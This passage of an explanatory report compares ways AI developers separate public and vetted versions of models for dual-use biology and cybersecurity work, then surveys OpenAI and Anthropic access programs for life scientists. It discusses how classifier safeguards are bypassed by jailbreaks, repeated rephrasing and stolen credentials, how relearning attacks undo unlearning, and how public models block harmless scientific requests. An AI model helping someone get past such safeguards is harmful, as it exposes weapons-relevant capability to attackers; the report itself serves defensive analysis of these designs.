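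Exemption is safer whenever *v* is smaller than *e*, meaning that vetting lets through a smaller share of the attackers' requests than of the scientists'. Even fairly careless vetting should meet this condition. Compared with exempting nobody, exemption adds a risk that grows with *v*, and no developer knows the value of *v*.

The arithmetic is simplified. It treats all malicious requests as equally dangerous, but an attacker skilled enough to pass vetting may do more with an answer. It also assumes that the fuller version answers every dual-use request, but Anthropic and OpenAI both keep some safeguards on theirs, so fewer than five of those requests might succeed. Finally, it counts requests instead of people, and one person can try many times. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting past the classifier, someone who rephrased a question 20 times would have a 64% chance of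 getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a wording that works once will probably work again. Help Net Security reported that the safeguards on the 5.2 models look for misuse across multiple requests, which makes repeated attempts easier to notice.

### Retraining the model: GPT-5.4-Cyber

An exemption loosens only the safeguards outside the model. If the model has learned to refuse a kind of work, it will still refuse after the developer turns off every classifier. This seems to matter little for Mythos. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, and that it kept helping with dual-use security tasks while refusing malicious ones at about the same rate as other recent Claude models.

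OpenAI, by contrast, began training its models specifically for safety in cybersecurity with GPT-5.2 and added further safeguards with GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. To serve defenders, it therefore also used permissive fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a variant of a model further so that it refuses less in one field. On 14 April 2026, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to be "cyber-permissive".

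OpenAI says the further training lets the variant carry out legitimate security tasks that the standard GPT-5.4 would decline, and also gives it new abilities, such as binary reverse engineering. Software companies usually distribute programs as compiled machine instructions, without the source code. Reverse engineering means working out what such a program does. An analyst can use this skill to check a program for malware or vulnerabilities without the maker's cooperation, and an intruder can use it to look for a way in. OpenAI did not describe the training data, so it is unclear whether the training taught GPT-5.4-Cyber this skill or mostly stopped it from refusing to use it.

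Anthropic restricts similar work with its classifiers, which in September 2026 redirected scans of compiled programs from Fable 5.1 to an Opus model.

OpenAI used both methods in the same program. Customers who passed the basic check got existing models whose safeguards interrupted dual-use work less often, which was enough for security education, defensive programming and responsible research on vulnerabilities. Only customers in the highest tiers, who had given further proof that they were defenders, could get GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI first released it to a limited group of security vendors, organisations and researchers. It warned that it might restrict use under zero data retention, where it keeps no copy of prompts and answers, and on other companies' platforms, where it can see less about who is using the model and why.

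A separate variant means more work for the developer. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute so that they could evaluate its capabilities and safeguards. The variant also becomes outdated along with the model it came from. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks before it began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber on 7 May 2026, according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Anthropic did not have to train a second model when it announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 together on 9 November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

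Unlike a switch that lifts safeguards, fine-tuning a separate variant lets the developer teach it skills that are useful only to defenders. Someone who gets past the public model's safeguards also doesn't get access to the variant. How much protection this gives depends on how much of the variant's ability came from the extra training. If GPT-5.4 already had most of that ability and merely refused to use it, a jailbreak of GPT-5.4 would expose most of it.

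### What the design gains, and what a bypass exposes

Classifier exemption is attractive to a developer because it doesn't require retraining the underlying model. The classifier is much smaller than the model it guards, so retraining it should cost far less. Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology block within two months of launch without releasing a new model. A developer can also measure the underlying model's dangerous abilities once, by testing it without safeguards, and know the worst that either version could do.

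The same flexibility lets a developer respond quickly when a safeguard fails. US export controls interrupted access to Fable 5 in June 2026 after the discovery of a jailbreak. By 1 July the model was back with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. That figure covers a technique Anthropic already knew about and doesn't measure how well the classifier would block a new one.

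The episode also shows the design's main weakness, which is that only a classifier separates many public accounts from the full capability. Anthropic judges that the model underlying Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judges, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. By that assessment, someone who bypassed the biology safeguards could get this help even if they had never applied for Mythos.

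Anthropic has tried to find such bypasses before others do. It tested Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards itself, commissioned tests from two outside organisations, and had Gray Swan, an AI security company, run automated ones. It reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. That is some evidence that the safeguards work, but these tests didn't cover biology and can't rule out a method that none of the testers tried. Since 2025 Anthropic has also paid outside researchers who find universal jailbreaks, and hired companies to watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked credentials. Leaked credentials matter more once exemptions exist, because a thief who takes over a vetted account gets the looser safeguards without having to defeat the classifier.

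Fallback protects only to the extent that the weaker model is worse at what the attacker wants, and a developer's cheaper models keep improving. Anthropic reports that in a 24-hour test of designing new proteins that bind to a target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 82.6%. The gap was wider in a cybersecurity test, at 76.3% against 67.6%. Protein binders mostly interest drug developers, and a small gap there doesn't mean a small gap on weapons. Still, Anthropic was sending blocked biology requests to the older Opus 5 in November 2026, when Opus 5.5 was already available. This keeps the gap wider, but it also means a wrongly blocked scientist gets an answer from an older model.

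None of these measures would hinder a thief who had copied the weights, because classifiers, fallback and account checks all run on the developer's servers.

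## Could the public model lack the hazardous knowledge altogether?

A developer could separate its two versions more strictly than Anthropic does by filtering hazardous material out of the public model's training data. A jailbreak or a theft of that model's weights would then expose much less. Vetted scientists would need another source for the material. The developer could train a second model on it, confine it to a removable part of a single model, or keep it in a library of documents that the model reads only for approved accounts.

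Because Fable and Mythos share the same weights, anything Anthropic filtered out of the training data is missing from both. Anthropic's assessment of what the underlying model could do without safeguards implies that any filtering left a good deal of hazardous knowledge in place.

Unlearning, which means training one model on everything and then deleting the dangerous knowledge from the public copy, would be simpler, but existing methods mostly suppress the knowledge, and a little further training brings it back. Researchers check for this with a relearning test, which imitates an attacker who has the model's weights. They train the model on the removed subject again and measure how much it recovers. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on a model with 800 million weights. Training on about half a million tokens of text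 (a token is a word or part of one) was enough to reverse most of the unlearning.

### Filtering the training data

A language model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text. Data filtering removes documents from that collection before pretraining begins. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They used a language model to extract technical terms from about 24,000 documents on dual-use biology. Their stronger filter dropped every document containing at least two of those terms, just over 8% of the pretraining documents. Their weaker filter did the same, but for the last part of the data, a small classifier checked the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% as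 much computing as the training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice exam whose questions are harmless but track knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for guessing at random, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models did worse than the unfiltered one, and no better than chance on a harder version that did not show the options side by side. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss on tests outside biology, including tests of general knowledge and everyday reasoning.

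O'Brien and colleagues ran a much longer relearning test than earlier ones. Their filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of biology text, whereas attackers can usually undo safeguards added after training within a few hundred steps. They concede that 10,000 steps is not many, because anyone who can run 100 can easily run thousands. They expect attackers to have more trouble finding good text to train on than running more steps. The WMDP exams and datasets, which are only a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge, cost more than $200,000 to make.

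In Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues used a classifier to find and remove documents containing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then pretrained a model of "medium" size on the rest. It answered 30.8% of questions on those subjects correctly, compared with 33.7% for a model trained on everything. Guessing scores 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the gain over guessing. Scores for prose, code, general knowledge and ordinary chemistry and biology did not fall significantly.

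The effect is small, partly because the unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance. Chen and colleagues also chose a filter setting that preserved scores on harmless subjects. When they filtered more aggressively, scores in ordinary chemistry and biology fell most. They did not run a relearning test, and their result is weak evidence of how much the same filter would remove from a model as capable as Fable.

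Chen and colleagues also found it hard to check a filter in advance. They had Claude write harmful and harmless sample documents and compared several classifiers on them. The most accurate was a large Claude model working from written rules, but it cost too much to run over the whole collection. When they used it as a second step after a cheaper classifier, a model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained without filtering. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the samples.

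### Why harmless knowledge nearby suffers

Some of the damage to neighbouring subjects comes from classifier mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* can catch 98% of hazardous documents, but at that setting 56% of the documents it flags are harmless. Hazardous passages also appear in otherwise ordinary documents, so a filter that removes whole documents also discards the good text around those passages.

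In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. If a long article mentions a drug dose once, their method hides the dose and keeps the rest. Such fragments can matter, since GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, learned some French from scattered phrases in English web pages.

Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering individual tokens from the training data preserved more biology than filtering whole documents did. On medical text, their largest token-filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing, compared with about one-thirtieth for document filtering. On two medical exams the filtered models scored around chance, with no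 noticeable drop in biology or other subjects. They were also ten times as resistant to relearning as models treated with a leading unlearning method.

An ordinary user who asks such a model about medicine may get a bad answer without warning, whereas Fable's users see a notice when a classifier sends them to a weaker model. Claude, acting as judge, rated the token-filtered models' replies to common health questions about ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. A developer would therefore want to train the filtered model to decline such questions. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did, although some researchers had feared that a model needs to know a subject to refuse questions about it.

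The rest of the damage comes from overlap between the subjects, and a better classifier would not prevent it. A paper on growing a dangerous virus also teaches cell culture and immunology, so a model trained without it has less material for learning both. Shilov and colleagues measured this by trying to remove biology from models of 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. Biology made up 3.7% of the text. When they dropped only the biology articles, the model did as well on medicine, chemistry and environmental topics as an ordinary model trained with 7% less computing. A stricter filter also dropped the articles on those neighbouring subjects, because some of them contain biology. This increased the loss on those subjects to the equivalent of 67% less computing, yet the model retained almost as much biology as with the first filter. Both filtered models improved on history,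 geography and culture, because the saved computing went to those subjects.

Biology is a much broader category than weapons knowledge, so these figures probably overstate what a careful developer would lose. But even a narrow filter needs a clear boundary between risky and safe knowledge, and Marshall and colleagues describe the present boundary as a gradient.

### Keeping the knowledge in a removable part

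Filtering produces a public model but not a fuller one for vetted scientists. Another approach is to train one model so that its knowledge of the hazardous subject sits in a part of the network that the developer can later delete. During training, a model predicts the next token, and the training program uses a calculation called the gradient to work out how to adjust each weight to improve the prediction. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) blocked some of these adjustments so that text on a chosen subject mainly changed a chosen part of the network. Deleting that part then removes much of the model's knowledge of the subject.

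Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. In their Wikipedia model they reserved a small part of every layer for biology: one of its 32 attention heads, which relate words to one another, and 64 of its 4,096 hidden units. They then treated each article according to its label:

- An article labelled as biology could change only the reserved part.
- For some articles labelled as other subjects, they switched the reserved part off, so that the rest of the model learned to work without it.
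- All remaining articles trained the whole model in the usual way.

After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. The model then did only as well on biology as an ordinary model trained with 1% of the computing, so this method removed the knowledge more cleanly than either filter did. The loss was 38% on medicine, chemistry and the environment, which was between the two filters' results, and about 5% on general knowledge.

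The model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to catch up with one that had never lost its knowledge of biology. A model trained with the strict filter needed the same amount, and one trained with the filter that dropped only biology needed 85 million. A model put through ordinary unlearning needed 13 million. The Wikipedia collection held roughly 137 million tokens of biology, so an attacker has to retrain the model on about two-thirds as much biology text as the collection held.

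Masking also handles missing labels better than data filtering does. In a separate experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the part of the model reserved for Spanish, the rest had learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from about one million tokens. They found that once the reserved part had specialised in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed that part too. With data filtering, a model learns normally from anything the filter misses.

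A tiered scheme also needs the fuller version to be good at the restricted subject, and strict masking makes it worse. With the settings that gave the cleanest public copy, the model before deletion was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the computing. Looser masking raised that figure to 70%, but it also raised the public copy's figure from 1% to 12%. Vaccine developers would presumably want the better model, but the settings that produce it would leave more hazardous knowledge in the public one.

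Roland and colleagues came closer to satisfying both groups. They left the ordinary network whole and attached four small modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised or private code. During training, a batch of virology papers always changed the virology module and, half the time, the shared network as well. The developer can switch each module on or off when the model runs. The 800-million-parameter model performed similarly to five separately filtered models on general text, on the subject they kept and on the subjects they removed. Switching on all four modules did not make the model worse at virology, although it had never trained with all four on.

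When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the training data, their model did as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model trained with 60% as much computing power. With data filtering, the figure was 85%. The 60% figure may overstate how much specialist knowledge remained, because the measure counts every token in a text, including everyday words and grammar. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models improve on specialist text mostly by learning such general language. The gap on the removed subjects widened as they increased model size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, which fits this explanation.

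Their relearning test, which used about half a million tokens, was weaker than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. They say a better-equipped attacker could recover part of the knowledge even from a filtered model. They also do not know whether the separation would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

### Finer divisions, and models that anyone can download

A module for all of virology is too broad for a scientist who needs only one family of viruses. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, divided knowledge much more finely. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia, treating each of the six million articles as a separate source. Some neurons were active for every article. Each article also had its own set of 100 neurons from a pool of 8,000, and these sets could overlap. Switching off an article's set removed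 most facts that appeared only in that article and preserved facts that appeared elsewhere. The model matched an ordinary one on standard language tests. In a second experiment, Ghosal and colleagues removed knowledge of the Harry Potter books, and the removal withstood a relearning attack that undid ordinary unlearning in fewer than ten steps.

The design suits copyright claims better than biosecurity. A publisher may want one article withdrawn, but it has no claim on facts that other sources also report. To withhold a dangerous method, a developer has to remove it wherever it appears, so it would need to group the sources by subject and label them correctly.

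Ghosal and colleagues also found that a model retrained without the target articles could still predict some of the facts found only in those articles, presumably by inferring them from related material. More capable models should be able to infer more, so even a model trained without any hazardous documents might still work out part of their content.

Developers that publish their weights cannot switch modules on for some users, because everyone has the same file. Roland and colleagues suggest deleting the dual-use modules before release. El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, instead publish the whole model and give authorised users a secret key. The key lists pairs of components, about 5% of the parameters in total, that must swap places to unlock the restricted abilities. They trained models of 180 million and 650 million parameters to work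 in both arrangements, which can add as little as 5% to the cost of pretraining. With the key, the larger model learned Spanish, and the smaller one recalled all 400 invented facts they had taught it. Without the key, the models showed neither ability.

El Feghali and colleagues report that the lock resists further training and the theft of part of the key. But if a vetted user leaked the whole key, anyone could unlock the copies already downloaded, and the developer could not change the lock on them. Hosted modules avoid this problem because the developer can switch a module off for one account.

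### The price of a second model

Training a separate filtered model for each group of users gives the clearest separation, and Roland and colleagues use it as the standard for judging their modules. But each version needs its own full pretraining run, so their five combinations of subjects would take five runs, compared with one for the modular model. A developer that wanted every combination of four subjects would need 16. The developer's servers also have to keep each version in memory, which is wasteful when few scientists use it. The modular model adds at most 10% to the active parameters in the layers it modifies.

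A developer could avoid most of the second training run by pretraining one filtered model and then training a copy further on the missing subject. Roland and colleagues tried this with small add-on adapters. The adapters did about as well as modules when one subject was restored, but performance generally fell when several were active at once. They warn that their setting favoured adapters, because each subject had only about 40 million tokens of text. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that teaching a subject after pretraining may work less well than including it from the start.

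Resistance to relearning also makes it harder for the developer to restore the knowledge for vetted scientists. If a filtered model still lags after 300 million tokens of biology text, the developer cannot restore professional-level virology with brief fine-tuning. But the developer has all the material it removed, while an attacker has to find or write some.

GPT-Rosalind, a model OpenAI built for the life sciences, shows that a company will maintain a separate model for scientists, but OpenAI's public models may still have the hazardous knowledge.

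### Hazardous text in the prompt

Filtering removes facts from a model but not its ability to use text it is given, such as a paper that an attacker pastes into the prompt or that the model retrieves with a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions that Claude had written from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered and unfiltered models both did well when given the abstract.

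The questions were designed to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. The test therefore shows that a filtered model can find an answer in a passage, which is a much easier task than turning many papers into a workable plan. O'Brien and colleagues add that a model gives an attacker little extra help if the text is easy to find, because the attacker could read it directly. This is reasonable for the models they trained but less convincing for a frontier model, which might explain a method, correct it or adapt it to different equipment.

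They found that circuit breaking, a form of further training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, was a partial remedy. Models with this training failed to answer even when given the abstract. But none of the defences they tried, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who first retrained the model and then supplied the text. A company that hosts its own model can also use a classifier to read the prompt. Anthropic's classifiers already check attached files and search results, so filtering and classifiers would cover each other's gaps.

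The same ability could let a developer serve vetted users without a second model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving a filtered model access to a database of dual-use documents only when it is working for trusted people. The developer could add or withdraw a document in minutes. The multiple-choice questions O'Brien and colleagues used do not show whether a model that first reads about virology in a prompt would be as useful to a virologist as one trained on the whole field.

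### Would this work at the scale of Fable?

The largest of these models has 6.9 billion parameters, and the researchers generally regard them as far smaller than frontier systems. Shilov and colleagues worry that large models learn so efficiently that a few documents missed by a filter could teach them the hazardous knowledge. Rathi and Radford, however, found that filtering became more effective with size, up to 1.8 billion parameters, and that stricter filtering could make up for a poor classifier if the developer spent enough on pretraining. Roland and colleagues saw the same trend up to 5 billion, although they ran their largest models only once.

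These findings can be reconciled. A larger model learns more from the few documents that get through the filter, but an unfiltered model of the same size learns far more from the full set, so the gap between the two grows. The gap doesn't show how much help the filtered model can still give, which is what a developer worried about weapons needs to know. Only testing a large filtered model for dangerous abilities could measure that, and most of these experiments test harmless substitutes because small models know too little to be dangerous.

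BioTIER tests refusals but does not check accuracy, so a filtered model that confidently gave a wrong protocol could count as having answered. A developer would therefore have to test knowledge and refusals separately.

### Four designs compared

Anthropic separates its tiers by exempting vetted users from classifiers, and OpenAI does so partly by fine-tuning a model to be more permissive. No developer is known to separate its tiers by filtering training data or using removable modules. Rathi and Radford say that most frontier laboratories do some basic data filtering, but O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that none had explained precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. Two of the researchers behind the modular model work at Anthropic, which also helped provide computing for the experiments. They warn that using the method in a commercial model would take significant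 effort and add complexity that developers may prefer to avoid.

The entries for separate training and removable modules in the table extrapolate from small research models.

| | Classifier exemption | Permissive fine-tuning | Separate training | Removable modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cost | Low: classifiers and an account setting | Moderate: further training, testing and hosting for each variant | High: a full pretraining run for each version, plus hosting | About one pretraining run in total, but difficult engineering |
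| If someone bypasses the public version's safeguards | The attacker reaches the full capability | The attacker reaches whatever the standard model already knew | The attacker finds little, but can supply hazardous text | Same as separate training while the module is off |
| If the public version's weights leak | The thief gets the full capability | The thief gets whatever the standard model already knew | The thief has to reteach the subject | The thief has to reteach the subject, provided the leaked copy omits the module |
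| Loss to ordinary users | Harmless requests blocked or sent to a weaker model | Refusals of dual-use requests by the standard model | Weaker answers in neighbouring subjects, possibly without warning | Weaker answers in neighbouring subjects, and perhaps a small general loss |
| Fineness of control | One account and one field, or narrower | One variant for each field or group of users | One model for each combination of subjects | Any combination of subjects chosen before pretraining |
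| Delay | Almost none for a new user; weeks to retrain a classifier | Weeks for each new model | Another pretraining run | Almost none for a new user; a new subject may need a new pretraining run |
| Known use for tiers | Anthropic's Fable and Mythos | OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber | None | None |

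## What can life scientists apply for today?

As of late November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic ran five programs between them for life scientists who need more than the public models provide. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program and OpenAI's Special Access Program loosen the biology safeguards on general models. OpenAI's newer Trusted Access for Biology Research apparently does the same. The other two, GPT-Rosalind and Rosalind Biodefense, give access to a separate model that OpenAI built for biology.

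All five deal with organisations or research teams, so a scientist normally applies through an employer. Google DeepMind also has a trusted-access program, and some developers of specialised biological tools have tried or considered restricting access.

### OpenAI's general models with fewer blocks

OpenAI set up its first program for biologists, the Life Science Research Special Access Program, after releasing ChatGPT agent in July 2025. ChatGPT agent is a version of ChatGPT that can carry out long tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated it as its first model with "High" capability in biology under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities, and says it switched on stronger safeguards at the same time. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" doing legitimate work, and the program is meant for some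 of them.

As of July 2026, that program still gave more detailed dual-use answers while blocking weaponization "or other acute risks", and OpenAI's ordinary usage policies still applied. There was no public application form. Institutions with an existing OpenAI service agreement requested a form from their account representative. A laboratory whose members paid for their own ChatGPT subscriptions would have had no representative to ask.

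OpenAI doesn't list the subjects on which the models answer more fully after approval, so applicants can't tell in advance whether they will get help with, say, a protocol for growing a particular virus. SecureBio's BioTIER sets such limits with several hundred specific prompts, whereas OpenAI has described its own limit in a phrase.

By 1 September 2026 OpenAI also had a program with a public application form, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. The program covers OpenAI's general models, which the company calls "mainline". Organisations without an existing contract can apply, and OpenAI's standard services agreement then governs their use.

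The applicant has to show who they are, that they belong to the organisation and that they have authority to apply for it. The research purpose must also fit the institution's mission. A marine biology institute asking for help with marine toxins would presumably pass this check more easily than a software company making the same request. OpenAI can ask for more documents before approval and at any time after it.

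Acceptable uses include biomedical research, vaccine and drug development, diagnostics, public-health work, genomics, laboratory support, biosafety, regulatory work, supervised teaching and due diligence, in which an investor checks the science behind a company before buying into it. Few legitimate biology organisations would fall outside this list. But each customer may use the access only for the activities described in its own approved application. Customers must report any material change to what they wrote on the form, so a group approved for vaccine work would have to tell OpenAI if it moved into toxicology.

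OpenAI also requires applicants to confirm that they have a misconduct policy, basic controls against insiders who might abuse their access, and a way to report violations, such as an anonymous channel for whistleblowers. Its examples of insider controls are regular reviews of who has access, separation of duties for people in privileged roles, and background checks where appropriate. One named person must take charge of insider threats and oversee use of the program, and the organisation must report suspected misuse within 24 hours.

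This resembles the institutional vouching that Feldman and colleagues proposed, but OpenAI adds a financial incentive. If someone uses the organisation's credentials in breach of the terms and a third party makes a claim against OpenAI, the organisation pays. Government bodies that cannot legally agree to this, possibly including some public universities, are exempt.

OpenAI does not say on the form what an organisation gains by being approved. Anyone can use the mainline models, so the benefit is presumably fewer refusals in biology, but the form gives no examples and doesn't specify what remains blocked. OpenAI also doesn't explain how this program relates to the Special Access Program, which seems to offer much the same thing. The clearest difference is that the Special Access Program requires an existing service agreement and a conversation with a representative, while this program starts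 with a public form.

Organisations that need OpenAI's "most bio-capable models" for advanced research have to look elsewhere, and the form directs them to GPT-Rosalind.

### GPT-Rosalind

GPT-Rosalind is a reasoning model that OpenAI built for biology, drug discovery and translational medicine, the work of turning laboratory findings into treatments. OpenAI announced it on 16 April 2026 in *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) and named it after Rosalind Franklin, whose research helped reveal the structure of DNA. OpenAI designed it to reason about molecules, proteins, genes and disease, and to carry out tasks that take several steps and tools, such as reviewing the literature on a protein and then planning an experiment. In OpenAI's own tests, it outperformed the general model GPT-5.4 on some research tasks but not all.

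At first, only qualified Enterprise customers in the United States could use OpenAI's Rosalind model, as a research preview. On 11 September, OpenAI ended the preview and opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide. Published prices took effect on 5 October. OpenAI also promised eligible organisations access to later Rosalind models as it released them.

An organisation that wants the model goes through a "qualification and safety review". OpenAI judges it on three principles:

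- The research must be legitimate and have a clear public benefit.
- The organisation must have governance, compliance and controls that prevent misuse.
- It must limit the model to approved users in a secure, well-managed environment.

OpenAI evidently doesn't treat "clear public benefit" as a hard test for companies that want to sell drugs. At launch it named Amgen and Moderna, two large drug and vaccine makers, among its customers, alongside the Allen Institute, a non-profit research organisation, and Thermo Fisher Scientific, which supplies laboratories. The third principle may be harder for a university to meet, because academic laboratories have students who come and go and visitors who bring their own laptops, whereas a company can give the model to a fixed team on managed computers.

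Approved users can access GPT-Rosalind through ChatGPT, the OpenAI API and the coding agent Codex. OpenAI also released a life sciences plugin for Codex that connects a model to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources, for tasks such as looking up a protein's structure or searching for similar DNA sequences. Anyone can use the plugin with OpenAI's general models, including scientists who haven't applied for GPT-Rosalind or were turned down.

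Unlike Mythos, GPT-Rosalind is a separate model from the public one, and OpenAI mainly describes its ability in biology. OpenAI says it keeps strong safeguards against biological misuse, but doesn't say in its announcement whether GPT-Rosalind refuses fewer dual-use requests than a general OpenAI model. A laboratory that is held up by refusals therefore can't assume that GPT-Rosalind will help. It might do better with one of the programs for general models, even if the model offered is less capable in biology.

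### Rosalind Biodefense

On 29 May 2026 OpenAI added two ways for people working on defence against epidemics and biological attacks to get access to GPT-Rosalind. Through the first, Rosalind Biodefense, OpenAI pays for approved developers to use the model and helps them launch tools that strengthen public defences. OpenAI suggests work on epidemiological modelling, early detection, screening and non-pharmaceutical interventions (measures that slow a disease without drugs, such as ventilation or masks). Universities, non-profit organisations, government-affiliated groups and "mission-driven companies" from any country can apply.

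Fourth Eon Biosecurity, one of the first participants, builds software to screen orders for synthetic DNA. It assesses sequences by what they would do, which could help it spot a dangerous design that doesn't closely resemble any known pathogen. The company planned to test GPT-Rosalind for analysing sequences and writing detailed threat assessments.

The second route is for selected US government and allied partners with approved missions in public health or biodefence. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs and evaluates possible treatments for emerging threats, is examining how GPT-Rosalind can help scientists choose better candidates. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory intends to build the model into a protein-engineering platform that screens mutant enzymes. The platform's stated purposes include characterising emerging biological threats, and a safety classifier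 on a public model might well block requests for such work. OpenAI is also giving access to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which aims to have vaccines ready within 100 days of an epidemic threat appearing.

Until September, Rosalind Biodefense was unusual in being open to applicants outside the United States. A European group could apply in May for access to build an outbreak detector, but had to wait to use GPT-Rosalind for cancer research. Since the general program went global, the biodefence route's main advantage has been that OpenAI sponsors the access. The route is narrower than its name might suggest, because OpenAI wants usable products and interventions and says it aims to do more than speed up research "in the abstract". An immunologist with a basic question about how a virus infects cells would probably fit the general program better.

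### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic took longer to open its fuller version to biologists. When it launched Mythos 5 for cyber defenders in June 2026, it said only that a broader trusted-access program would follow. By late August it was building a program for life scientists with the US government, and said it had enrolled the first participants and expected to increase access soon.

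The program remained closed to most scientists for some weeks after that. In early September, R&D World described it as invitation-only and limited to selected US organisations. Anthropic said around then that it expected to open enrolment soon. By 9 November, organisations could apply without an invitation. Anthropic said that day, in an announcement quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026), that organisations pursuing "beneficial applications in cybersecurity or biomedical research" could apply through "recently expanded" programs.

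Approved organisations get access to Mythos 5.2. This helps most in virology and the other subjects that Anthropic treats as dual-use, because Help Net Security reported that Fable 5.2 still blocked most biology research tasks in November. A vetted laboratory should get answers to many of these requests from Mythos 5.2, the stronger model.

It is less clear which other models the life sciences program covers. As of 17 November, Anthropic listed Mythos 5.2, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and future models for security teams in its cyber program. For life scientists, it named only Mythos 5.2 and otherwise referred to "advanced capabilities". The difference could matter to a laboratory that wants to use a cheaper model for routine work, because the Opus models have their own biology safeguards.

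A Chinese-language press report describes a standard grant, which covers a team and must be renewed every year, and a high-risk grant, which covers a single project and must be renewed every six months. Anthropic does not mention either on its product page for Mythos 5.2, so applicants should confirm them with the company. If the report is accurate, the high-risk grant resembles the project-specific checks in Carter and Butchello's framework and would let Anthropic reconsider its decision as the work changes. But a virologist on a five-year research award would have to renew it about nine times.

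Vetted users pay $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Mythos 5.2, the same as for Fable 5.2. A faster mode costs twice as much. At the standard rate, having the model read 200 papers of 15,000 tokens each would cost $24, and having it write 100,000 tokens of analysis would cost $4. An agent that works for hours rereads much of its material, so a real project could cost far more than $28.

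### Cheap seats for scientists

Anthropic makes two other offers to researchers that are easy to confuse with the verification program. In August it opened 10,000 seats on a one-year Claude team plan to scientists around the world. A standard seat is free, and a premium seat, with five times the usage limit, costs $15 a month. Applicants must be principal investigators (scientists who lead a laboratory) or hold an equivalent post at an academic or non-profit institution. Once Anthropic has verified this, they can add the rest of their laboratory. Premium seats for a group of seven would cost $1,260 a year.

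Laboratories that need more can apply to Anthropic's AI for Science program for up to $50,000 in credits per project. The program had mostly supported biology, but Anthropic said in August that it also wanted to fund other sciences. The credits pay for API use, and as of January 2026 they covered only Anthropic's standard models.

Neither offer loosened any safeguard, so as of August biologists and chemists still had to use Opus-class models for their research. The check for the seats establishes that an applicant runs a real laboratory at a real institution. A developer that granted access to the fuller version on this check alone would be vetting much less than Anthropic and OpenAI do, since it would learn nothing about the project or how the institution controls access.

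### A virologist and a biotech company apply

Two hypothetical scientific applicants in late November 2026 are a virologist and a biotech company. The virologist leads a laboratory at a Canadian university and is weakening a respiratory virus for use in a live vaccine. The company, which is in Boston and has 40 employees, designs proteins that bind to a receptor on tumour cells. Both have the same problem with Fable 5.2, because it falls back to Opus 5 on virology and molecular design.

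The discounted seats are the easiest thing for the virologist to get, because she runs an academic laboratory and can register and add her students. Her vaccine questions will still go to Opus-class models, which may refuse some of them. The company can't register, because the plan is for academic and non-profit institutions. It would pay the ordinary price for Claude and face the same blocks.

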